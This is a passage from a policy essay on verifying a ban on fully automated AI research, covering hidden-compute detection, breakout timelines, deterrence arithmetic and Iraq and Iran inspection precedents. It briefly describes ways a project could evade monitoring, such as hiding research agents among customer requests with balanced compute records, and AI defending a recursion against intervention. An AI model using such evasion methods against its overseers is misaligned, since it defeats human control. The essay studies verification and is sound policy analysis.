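IFP also proposes a contest in which teams would make mock agreements about small clusters and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had done so. Each cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough for at most about a thousand H100s, so success would not prove that the methods work at a site a hundred times larger. But the contest could include the case that compute accounting misses: one team could hide research agents among real customers' requests, keep compute records that add up, and have a person approve each experiment, while the other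 teams tried to work out who was directing the research.

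## Finding undeclared research in time

Resident auditors and power meters can monitor only declared data centers. A government that wanted to run fully automated research in secret would need chips, a capable model and a few people it trusted. Other governments would have to notice one of these, decide what to do and stop the project before it gave that government a decisive lead. Their chances depend largely on how many chips the project needs, because larger sites are easier to find.

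### How much computation new ideas take

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model that the researchers trained for the paper introducing it, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also worked out the capacity of their hardware.

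The totals vary widely. Developing the transformer took one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A later method, which trains a model to predict several words at once, took almost 10,000 times as much computation. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some still required hundreds of chips for a short test.

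Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The result was similar for a limit of eight H100s. Scher puts the GPT-2 limit at around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

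The study probably underestimates how much compute research needs. It counts the experiments in published papers and leaves out failed attempts, later tests on a larger scale, and secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Google. Barnett could also identify the hardware used for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Most of the other 13 took more than 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s over a month. But he expects researchers with few chips would learn to use them more carefully.

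New ideas also take more and more computation to develop. Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost none, the amount grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

### Why a serious project would need more chips

An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who say this happens often. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret project with eight chips might produce a hundred promising ideas without learning which would work at larger scale. Scher concludes that researchers trying to advance the best models would need more computing power, which would make them easier to detect.

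This rules out the smallest hidden projects, but a medium-sized one could still do a great deal of research. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 H100s and divides them equally between research agents and experiments. Under the assumptions used earlier for a declared data center, half the chips could run about 50,000 agents. The other half could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, which Barnett projects would be enough to test a typical innovation in 2028.

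A site of this size is also about the smallest that outsiders can reliably find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that they could detect most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This is a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries could not rule out a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

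### Looking for buildings and counting chips

Satellites have exposed secret military projects before. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021) describes how private researchers used commercial images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos in western China. Electricity use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

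But unlike a missile silo, which has only one use, a data center might be serving a bank. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it, because AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret deals. Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power.

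Counting chips may therefore work better than searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the data centers for only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in secret data centers, though most of it probably belongs to ordinary businesses.

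If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, nobody could hide new ones, and governments would mainly have to find chips sold before the agreement began. A state that expected an agreement might start hiding chips early. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* considers this danger in a scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. A commenter on the project's follow-up post, *Plan A*, quotes the scenario's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year ahead. Half a percent of today's chips would be about 100,000. Governments that want an agreement later therefore have a reason to start registering chips now.

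### Informants and intelligence

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Neither requires new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could have human sources in place within a year.

An agreement could reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer at a secret Chinese or American laboratory would risk prison by reporting it, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. International inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit.

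Intelligence agencies could look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring AI researchers for an unexplained project. They could also intercept communications at AI developers, data centers and chip manufacturers. An AI agreement could protect these national technical means from interference, as the ABM Treaty did. But AI companies would resist this because intercepted messages might contain valuable research.

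Several weak detection methods can be useful together. If satellites, financial records and informants each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a project within a year, and the chances were independent, the combined chance would be 66 percent. In practice it would be lower against a state that took precautions against all three. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of national intelligence unclear. Their analysis concerns projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it gives little reason to think smaller ones would be found.

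Scher guesses that making advanced AI research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. A ban on automated research alone would also lose this benefit, because human-led research would remain legal and well funded. A secret project could then recruit from a large profession and use its published discoveries.

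### Challenge inspections

A tip or a suspicious image would rarely be enough to justify sanctions, let alone an attack, but a challenge inspection of the building could settle the matter. If the agreement required governments to register all large clusters, an unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever it was running, so inspectors would not have to work out who was directing the research.

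Inspectors would still need to know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. If inspectors made 20 surprise visits a year to sites chosen at random from 20,000, each site would have a one in a thousand chance of a visit in a given year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right. One likely reason is that demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might have revealed a spy. The right may still have discouraged some violations.

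An AI agreement could make such visits more routine by giving each government a fixed number a year, with no need to explain its choice of site. A quota would also limit harassment. The American-Russian nuclear treaty New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, though only at declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But the host might have other secrets in the building, so the agreement would need a way to show inspectors the chips without showing them everything else.

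### What automation takes away

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay, lists common objections to the idea that a company could keep a recursion secret. One is that building superintelligence would take a huge workforce, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. Another is that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out.

Leaks become less likely to expose a secret project as AI systems replace its researchers. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 99 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. If the project needs only a month, the chance falls to 34 percent with 500 people and less than 2 percent with 20. A state would also choose its 20 people for their loyalty, so the figures for the smaller group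 may be too high.

Scher observes that most AI research today takes both experts and computing power, but that once AI systems can do the research, only computing power will be essential. Governments would then see fewer signs of undeclared research such as suspicious job offers and disappearing scientists, and would depend more on tracking chips.

They could also protect the models, since a secret project without a capable model would have to steal or train one. Scher therefore recommends tighter security for models that could automate AI research, although he doubts that companies could keep out a determined state. AI Futures Project leaves open whether anyone will be able to tell early on if theft can be prevented. A failed theft might give a useful warning, but a successful one might go unnoticed. A state that had legally developed its own model would not need to steal one.

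A secret project might eventually need more chips than it could hide. If it took its new training method to a declared data center, inspectors reviewing the code there could ask for evidence that humans had developed the method. Scher regards such reviews as especially valuable. They would help stop a state from exploiting secret discoveries on a large scale, but would not catch a project that stayed at its hidden site.

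### Four clocks

Breakout time is the time between a party's first violation and the point at which others can no longer stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. To stop a violator, the other parties have to complete three steps within that time:

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

Detection ends when a government has evidence it takes seriously. Decision time includes asking for an explanation, inspecting the site and agreeing on what to do. Response time lasts until the forbidden research stops. Sanctions might take years to change a government's mind, so their response time would be long. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection.

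The following figures are invented, but they show how the delays add up.

| | Declared data center | Hidden data center |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 days, until the next monthly check | 180 days, until a tip or an intelligence report |
| Decision | 20 days | 30 days |
| Response | 3 days to switch off the chips | 14 days to force a shutdown |
| Total | 53 days | 224 days |

The decision times are fairly optimistic. The deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would use up about six days before inspectors entered the site. They would then have to examine it, and the governments would have to agree on what the inspectors had found.

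### A recursion lasting weeks

Suppose a company can complete a recursion in four weeks with a million chips at declared sites. The other parties need 53 days to act, so they would be almost a month too late. They may have only two weeks, because a half-finished recursion might already produce AI good enough to defend the project against cyberattacks.

Monthly checks would be inadequate. The governments might stop a violation within a week if inspectors monitored the site continuously and noticed it in two days, and if the governments had already agreed to suspend the work while they investigated. They would have to accept that some of these suspensions would be mistakes.

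A state might instead expel the inspectors and start a recursion openly. Others would know almost immediately, but they could no longer count on anyone at the site to switch off the chips. The AI Futures Project post mentions a criticism of its plan by Tom Davidson, who calls large stocks of restricted chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the rules broke down. A narrow ban on automated research has the same weakness, since it would let companies keep building data centers for other purposes.

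A hidden project would have fewer chips, so it would be slower. AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the computing power for research would take about six times as long, with an 80 percent chance that the multiple is between 3.5 and 8. A four-week recursion would then take about 24 weeks on 100,000 hidden chips, with a range of 14 to 32 weeks. The other parties need 224 days (32 weeks), so they would probably still be too late.

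With only 10,000 chips, the project would be much slower. If the sixfold delay applied again, it would take almost three years, giving the other parties ample time. AI Futures Project does not say the rule extends this far, and the calculation assumes the hidden project starts with the same model and methods as the company. Still, the calculation suggests that finding the largest hidden sites would help a great deal, even if governments never found the smallest.

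### A recursion lasting a year

If the recursion took a year at a declared data center, the other parties could stop it with about ten months to spare. They would have time to repeat an inspection, hear the company's explanation and try sanctions before anyone considered force.

On 100,000 hidden chips, the same recursion would take about six years. Informants and intelligence agencies would have many chances to discover it, and legal research elsewhere might overtake it. The danger would be greater if the state had hidden enough chips to work at full speed. The recursion would then take 224 days, and if the other parties could no longer intervene after the halfway point, they would be about six weeks too late.

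### The dispute over speed

Abecassis thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections of months to years, and think rivals would have "plenty of time to disrupt" it. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spying and sabotage could keep up with the fast takeoff that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes, which would last minutes, hours or days.

The two sides may be closer than this suggests. The MIRI draft treaty, which Abecassis helped to write, says that AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years", almost the same range that Hendrycks and Khoja give. Abecassis could still believe that a recursion might take only weeks, since a treaty has to prepare for more than the most likely case.

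Nobody has observed a recursion, and Scher notes that outsiders do not know how much a shortage of computing power holds back research at the leading companies. A recursion would more plausibly take months or years if AI systems mostly have to wait for large experiments, but it could take weeks if they can make rapid progress with small ones. Barnett's findings give some support to the second possibility, but they concern individual inventions, and a recursion would need many that also worked together at scale.

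Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that weeks is not the best guess for how long a recursion would take, but "months" is less reassuring than they make it sound. Under the invented figures, three months would be enough time to stop a violation at a declared data center, but much too little to find and stop a well-equipped hidden project. An agreement also has to work if the best guess is wrong. If governments prepared for a four-week recursion and it took longer, they would lose money and some useful research, but if they prepared for a year and it took four weeks, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

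### How much margin an agreement needs

A margin of a few days would be too small, because the first tip might lead inspectors to the wrong building. To have time to fail once and start again, the parties would need about twice the totals in the table, or three and a half months for declared data centers and 15 months for hidden ones. Continuous monitoring and a shutdown procedure agreed in advance could reduce the first figure to a few weeks. The second would be harder to reduce because it depends mostly on luck and informants.

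Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback, an earlier red line "with wider safety margins", could apply to chips or to models.

Limits on unregistered chips look like the better way to gain time against hidden projects. Companies could still use their chips commercially but could not keep them secret. If governments could limit any hidden stock to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even a recursion that took four weeks at a leading company might take years in secret. But the limit would have to tighten over time. If better methods keep cutting the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, in two years 10,000 chips might do what 90,000 can do now. By then a dangerous project might fit into a site too small for satellites to identify.

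A limit on models' abilities would also add time, because a secret project would first have to train a model that could do its research. Barnett's figures imply that developers used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train the leading models of 2025. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 hidden H100s would need between one and ten months for a training run of that size. Scher suggests limiting the amount of code in a model's training data and the model's score on tests of AI research, though he notes that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. The limit would have to take effect before a capable model exists, because a state that had one could copy it to a hidden site and skip those months of training. AI systems already do a significant part of AI research.

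The register would not give inspectors extra time to catch a violation at a declared data center, because the violator would already have the chips. Governments could restrict the total number of chips in each country. By AI Futures Project's estimate, a tenfold cut would stretch a four-week recursion to about 24 weeks, well beyond the 15 that a cautious agreement with monthly checks would need. It would also deprive the AI industry of most of its computing power, which few governments that preferred a narrow ban would accept. Constant monitoring and a fast, tested way to switch off the chips would be much less burdensome, but they would work only if the host could not expel the inspectors and carry on.

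## Whether the threat of sabotage helps or hinders agreement

A government that planned to cheat could expel the inspectors first. The threat of sabotage is one way to make it expect to lose by doing so, which makes expulsion less likely. But a rival might also attack a government that had kept its promises, either by mistake or in bad faith. A simple calculation helps to compare this risk with the benefit of deterrence.

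### When a state would comply

Suppose a state has signed a ban on fully automated research and is deciding whether to break it. V is the value to the state of complying, G is its gain from a successful violation, L is its loss if other states stop the violation, and q is the chance that they stop it in time. The state complies if

V ≥ (1 − q)G − qL

The right-hand side is the average result of cheating. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of failure that keeps the state honest:

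q ≥ (G − V) ÷ (G + L)

The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose complying is worth 10 to a state, a successful violation is worth 100, and a failed violation is worth −20, perhaps because of sanctions. To deter a violation, the other states then need a 75 percent chance of stopping it. If they also threaten to wreck the violator's data centers, a failed violation might be worth −50, and a 60 percent chance would be enough.

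If a state that complies still has a 20 percent chance of suffering a mistaken attack, and loses 50 when that happens, complying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2 on average. The other states then need a 68 percent chance of stopping a violation, so the mistakes cancel just over half of the threat's effect.

A treaty could offer rewards instead. If trade, chips or shared research raised the value of complying to 30, a 58 percent chance would be enough even if the loss from failure were only 20.

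| | Value of complying (V) | Loss from failure (L) | Chance of a mistaken attack | Chance of stopping a violation needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions only | 10 | 20 | 0 | 75% |
| Threat of sabotage | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60% |
| Threat of sabotage, with mistakes | 10 | 50 | 20% | 68% |
| Larger benefits, sanctions only | 30 | 20 | 0 | 58% |
| Larger benefits and threat, with mistakes | 30 | 50 | 20% | 57% |

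When the benefits are small, the threat of sabotage is useful despite the risk of mistaken attacks, and would do harm only if the chance of one rose above about 38 percent. When the benefits are larger, the threat adds almost nothing, because a state has more to lose from a mistaken attack. The threat would do harm in this case if the chance of a mistaken attack rose above 22 percent.

A state that values compliance at −2 also has little reason to sign. It might sign anyway if rivals would threaten its projects whether or not it joined. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat to lead to inspections in this way.

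The model omits a great deal. It describes one state making one decision, but two rivals would watch each other for years, and each would have a reason to cheat if it feared the other was cheating. It leaves out the harm an attack could bring on the attacker, including war. It also treats the loss and the chance of failure as separate, although sabotage affects both.

The gain from cheating is especially uncertain. A government that expected a recursion to bring lasting dominance might value it at 1,000 instead of 100. If complying is worth 10 and there are no mistaken attacks, the other states would then need a 97 percent chance of stopping the project to deter it with sanctions, or 94 percent with the threat of sabotage. Harsher punishment therefore makes little difference, and deterrence depends almost entirely on whether the other states can find and stop the project.

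### Hiding from the threat

The model also assumes a fixed chance of stopping a violation, but a threatened state can lower that chance. Suppose rivals have a 70 percent chance of stopping a recursion while data centers are in the open. According to the table, sanctions alone would not deter the state, because they work only if the chance is at least 75 percent, but the threat of sabotage would, even allowing for mistakes. If the state responded by moving research underground, and the chance fell to 60 percent, cheating would be worthwhile again. In this example, the threat lowers the required chance by seven percentage points, so it does harm if hiding lowers the actual chance by more than that.

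Delaney thinks the United States might move its AI development underground, or spread training over many sites, if China began to sabotage it. The move would be slow and expensive, but once it was complete, a promise to stop threatening sabotage would not bring the research back into the open.

Rivals may also misread the concealment. Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as proof of belligerence if a state fortified its data centers and refused to talk, but a state that only feared an attack would have the same reason to fortify them as one that planned to fully automate AI research.

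### Why a threat needs an assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* that a threat influences a state only if the state can avoid the punishment by obeying. "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Schelling adds that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. A government that expected sabotage whatever it did might therefore start a recursion before the sabotage happened.

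Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make someone act. "Do not start a recursion" is a deterrent threat, while "Admit our inspectors or we will disable your data centers" is a compellent one. Supporters of MAIM need both, because they want the threat first to prevent a recursion and then to bring about verification.

An assurance that a state won't be attacked if it complies is easier to believe when the threat is meant to deter rather than compel. Each month that the state refrains from a recursion and nobody attacks it, the assurance becomes more credible. A state told to admit inspectors has to give something up first, and cannot know whether the next demand will be for its code or its chips. Compellence also needs a deadline and a clear statement of what would satisfy the threatening side, and a demand to "cooperate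 on AI safety" includes neither.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion is more likely to succeed when both the threat and the promise of restraint are credible. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the political scientist Reid Pauly examines efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He finds that doubts about assurances were more often the obstacle than doubts about threats.

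Pauly describes three ways in which even a sincere government can fail to reassure its target, and all three could occur in negotiations over AI:

- It may attach the same punishment to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. If the United States wanted China both to admit inspectors and to stop copying American models, China might expect sabotage to continue after it had admitted them.
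- Another state may carry out the punishment. An American promise not to sabotage Chinese data centers would be worth less if an American ally could do it, or if Russia could do it and let the United States take the blame.
- It may learn something from the concession that leads it to demand more. A Chinese company that opened its logs might reveal that agents had been directing its research for months.

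The United States could address these causes by saying which threat would end when inspectors arrived, and by getting its allies to make the same promise. The agreement could forgive violations that a government declared by a fixed date. American officials could also tell China privately what they already knew, so that Chinese officials would not fear giving it away by opening the logs. American and British officials did this with Libya in 2003, when they shared intelligence about its secret nuclear purchases, and Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme.

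### What inspectors could give away

An honest government may also fear the inspections themselves. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their mathematical model, one state can arm secretly and the other can monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by using the information to attack. If detecting cheating requires more access than the host can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal.

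Suppose American inspectors need a 70 percent chance of detecting a recursion in a Chinese data center. Counting chips and measuring power would give them 40 percent, and reading code and questioning staff would give them 80 percent. If China can safely allow only the counting and measuring, the deal fails even if China does not intend to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The host would allow enough access for the risk of detection to deter cheating. This result relies on the model's assumptions, including that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, and inspectors looking for research agents among ordinary customers' requests would probably raise many.

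The conflict is worst when the forbidden activity is small, looks like something legal, and takes place near other secrets. Fully automated research fits this description quite well. The data center is large and visible, but the agents use a small part of it, run on the same chips as customer services, and may share the building with military work. *Proving the Negative*, by the AI researcher Mark Daley (2026), lists what a monitor might learn while checking whether a training run was within an agreed limit: how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security.

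The threat of sabotage makes it more dangerous for a host to let inspectors gather information. An inspector who counts chips may also pass the cooling plant, the power supply and the network equipment, which are obvious targets for a saboteur. If the inspector's government has already prepared to disable the data center, it can immediately use what the inspector saw. The threat may therefore increase the pressure to admit inspectors while reducing the access a host can safely give them.

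Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that AI companies are already easy to spy on and sabotage. If Chinese intelligence can read an American company's messages, an inspector's visit may add little. What matters in Coe and Vaynman's model is how much inspections improve the rival's position, so this answer is good for companies with weak security but poor for a military laboratory that has kept its secrets. It also suggests, awkwardly, that a company that improved its security against thieves would have more to lose from inspections.

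Better technology may not remove the problem, because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. According to Daley, a company might hand over harmless-looking records of chip use, and a later AI system might combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to work out the company's research schedule. A government would therefore have to consider what future systems could infer from the records it releases today.

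Daley thinks these fears could reinforce one another. A government that worries about spying restricts what inspectors can see. The inspectors become less certain, opponents of the agreement demand more access, and the government worries more. In the 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from seismology alone. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

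### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after losing the Gulf War in 1991. A United Nations commission called UNSCOM inspected its sites, and sanctions were to remain until Iraq complied. Saddam Hussein's government hid much of its biological programme until his son-in-law defected in 1995. The American-led investigation that followed the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

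Iraq nevertheless continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting his life. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. By their account, the CIA placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he slept. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security.

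Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, though some of their own analysts suggested that Saddam might also fear for his safety. The officials were wrong, and Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a similar inference from a hardened AI project.

Pauly emphasises a different cause. He finds from recordings of Saddam's meetings that Iraq tried never to reveal more than it thought its opponents already knew, and that it stopped making concessions when Saddam concluded that nothing would get the sanctions lifted. Coe and Vaynman reject an older explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, because Koblentz found no evidence for it.

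The first two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different requirements for an AI agreement. If spying was the main problem, the agreement needs inspectors who cannot pass information to saboteurs. If the sanctions were the main problem, it needs a reliable way to reward compliance. Saddam had both complaints, so removing only one might not have been enough.

Force also interrupted the inspections directly. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. It admitted a new UN team in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. This is good evidence that a credible threat can get inspectors into a country. But the United States invaded four months later, even though the inspectors had found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. Another government in Iraq's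 position might conclude that admitting inspectors would not prevent an invasion.

### Sabotage, a deal and air strikes in Iran

Iran's experience partly supports both sides of the dispute over MAIM. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at an enrichment plant that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were visiting regularly. Iran did not expel the inspectors, and five years later it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection. Covert sabotage therefore does not always prevent agreement.

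It is much harder to show that Stuxnet helped, because Iran was also under severe economic sanctions and the United States and Israel had threatened to bomb its nuclear sites. Pauly points to changes that made these threats easier for Iran to escape. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. American legislation limited how far Congress could interfere with lifting sanctions, and Israel decided not to attack alone for the time being. A supporter of sabotage could reply that these assurances would have achieved little without the pressure. Both explanations fit the events, and in both, a threat alone was not enough.

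The deal also reflected the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors monitored civilian nuclear plants closely but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. They think a deal that demanded perfect transparency might have been impossible.

The 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 percent. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the limits and, from 2021, restricted inspections. By 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent; bombs usually need about 90 percent.

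On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The inspectors have still not seen the plant. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that they do not know exactly where it is, although diplomats suspect it is in tunnels that the attackers also targeted.

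Inspectors regained some access for a time. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* describes visits to several undamaged sites by November 2025, after Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures that September. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this the only visit since June 2025, which conflicts with Qazinform's account.

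The IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was. As Libnanews points out, this does not show that Iran had diverted any of it to a weapon. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and in November its director general, Rafael Grossi, proposed a gradual return of inspectors. Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat.

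In Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi complains of "being bombed on the one hand" while the IAEA demands information on the other. He also questioned whether attackers might use what inspectors learned to plan more strikes, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. Both outlets favour Iran. Its government could be using the danger as an excuse, but a government that really feared another attack would raise much the same objections.

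In November, China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that inspections could fully resume only after "credible assurances that neither such attacks nor threats thereof will recur" (quoted in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*). China was supporting a partner and was not discussing AI, but American negotiators could expect the same argument from China if they asked to inspect its data centers while threatening to sabotage them.

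Defenders of the strikes can say that verification was already failing. Iran was enriching uranium far beyond what its power plants needed and had been restricting inspectors for years. The strikes may also have delayed any attempt to build a bomb. But although the attackers damaged the buildings, they lost track of the uranium. A similar attack on an AI project might destroy the chips but leave copies of the model in unknown places.

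### How far the two cases apply to AI

In both countries, threats may have helped inspectors get in, but attacks interrupted or ended their work. Two cases, each with several causes, cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that supporters of MAIM should distinguish between threatening sabotage and carrying it out.

Iran and Iraq were also much weaker than the states that threatened them. They could not inspect American weapons sites or do comparable damage to American territory. The United States and China could each inspect and sabotage the other, so a government that broke its promise not to attack would put its own data centers at risk. This might make their assurances more credible, but it also means that a mistaken attack could start a far larger war.

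Verification would also be different, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful results in advance. Counting chips comes close, but inspectors cannot physically measure a person's control over research. To be as confident as nuclear inspectors, they would have to see more of an AI company's work, which would make the host's fear of spying harder to overcome.

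### Protecting sites that inspectors can enter

An agreement could keep the threat of sabotage for violators while removing it for everyone else. Each party might promise not to attack a declared data center, by cyber or physical means, as long as inspectors had full access and had not found a violation. The promise would protect only sites on the register of data centers, so governments would have a reason to declare as many as possible.

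As a partial precedent, India and Pakistan have had an agreement since 1991 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. A promise not to attack needs to be explicit, because inspections alone give little protection. Some of the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025 were under IAEA safeguards. Najafi notes that IAEA bodies passed nearly ten resolutions in response to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, but these did not prevent the later attacks.

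Resident inspectors would make the promise somewhat more credible, because the United States would be reluctant to bomb a building with American inspectors inside. Withdrawing them first would warn China, as the departure of UNSCOM's staff warned Iraq in 1998. Inspectors would be less useful against secret cyberattacks, but they could help find out whether a failed cooling system was an accident or sabotage.

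A violator could abuse the promise of protection by running a recursion at a declared site. The promise would therefore have to lapse if the host expelled the inspectors or refused to suspend suspicious work, so that rivals would be free to act in the most dangerous case. But by then they might be unable to stop the recursion, so protected sites would also need continuous monitoring and a tested way to switch off the chips.

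### Joint findings before force

The parties could also agree that nobody may use force until a joint panel has examined the evidence. Suppose that, in the model, this reduced the chance of a mistaken attack from 20 percent to 5 percent. If complying is worth 10 and being sabotaged is worth -50, the chance of stopping a violation would then have to be 62 percent to deter it, rather than 68 percent. The panel would therefore be worthwhile if the delay it caused lowered the actual chance of stopping a violation by less than six percentage points.

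If both governments had to agree on a finding, the accused could block it, as China or the United States could under MIRI's draft treaty. A deadline would reduce this problem. The panel might have ten days to report, and the suspected work would stop during that time. If the panel could not agree, it would publish both opinions, and the accuser could then impose penalties short of force. The accuser could use force only if the accused restarted the work or removed the inspectors.

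A government determined to attack could still do so, but it would have to act before the panel reported or against the panel's published opinion, and other countries could see which it had done. Joint findings would also be of some use to an honest accuser, because its allies would be more willing to impose sanctions if the evidence did not come from a single intelligence service.

### Graduated penalties

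Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on a series of consequences, such as closer inspection and the loss of access to each other's markets. Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder also has steps, but a state would take them on its own and might begin with secret sabotage. Under an agreement, the accused party would know why it was being penalized and how to end the penalty.

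Milder first steps would reduce the harm from mistakes. If a false accusation led to a short suspension in which a complying state lost 5 instead of 50, a 62 percent chance of stopping a violation would be enough to deter it, again down from 68 percent, even if one complying state in five were still falsely accused. Combining a joint panel with milder first steps would lower the required chance to about 61 percent, almost as low as with no mistakes. This assumes that a real violator would still go on to lose 50.

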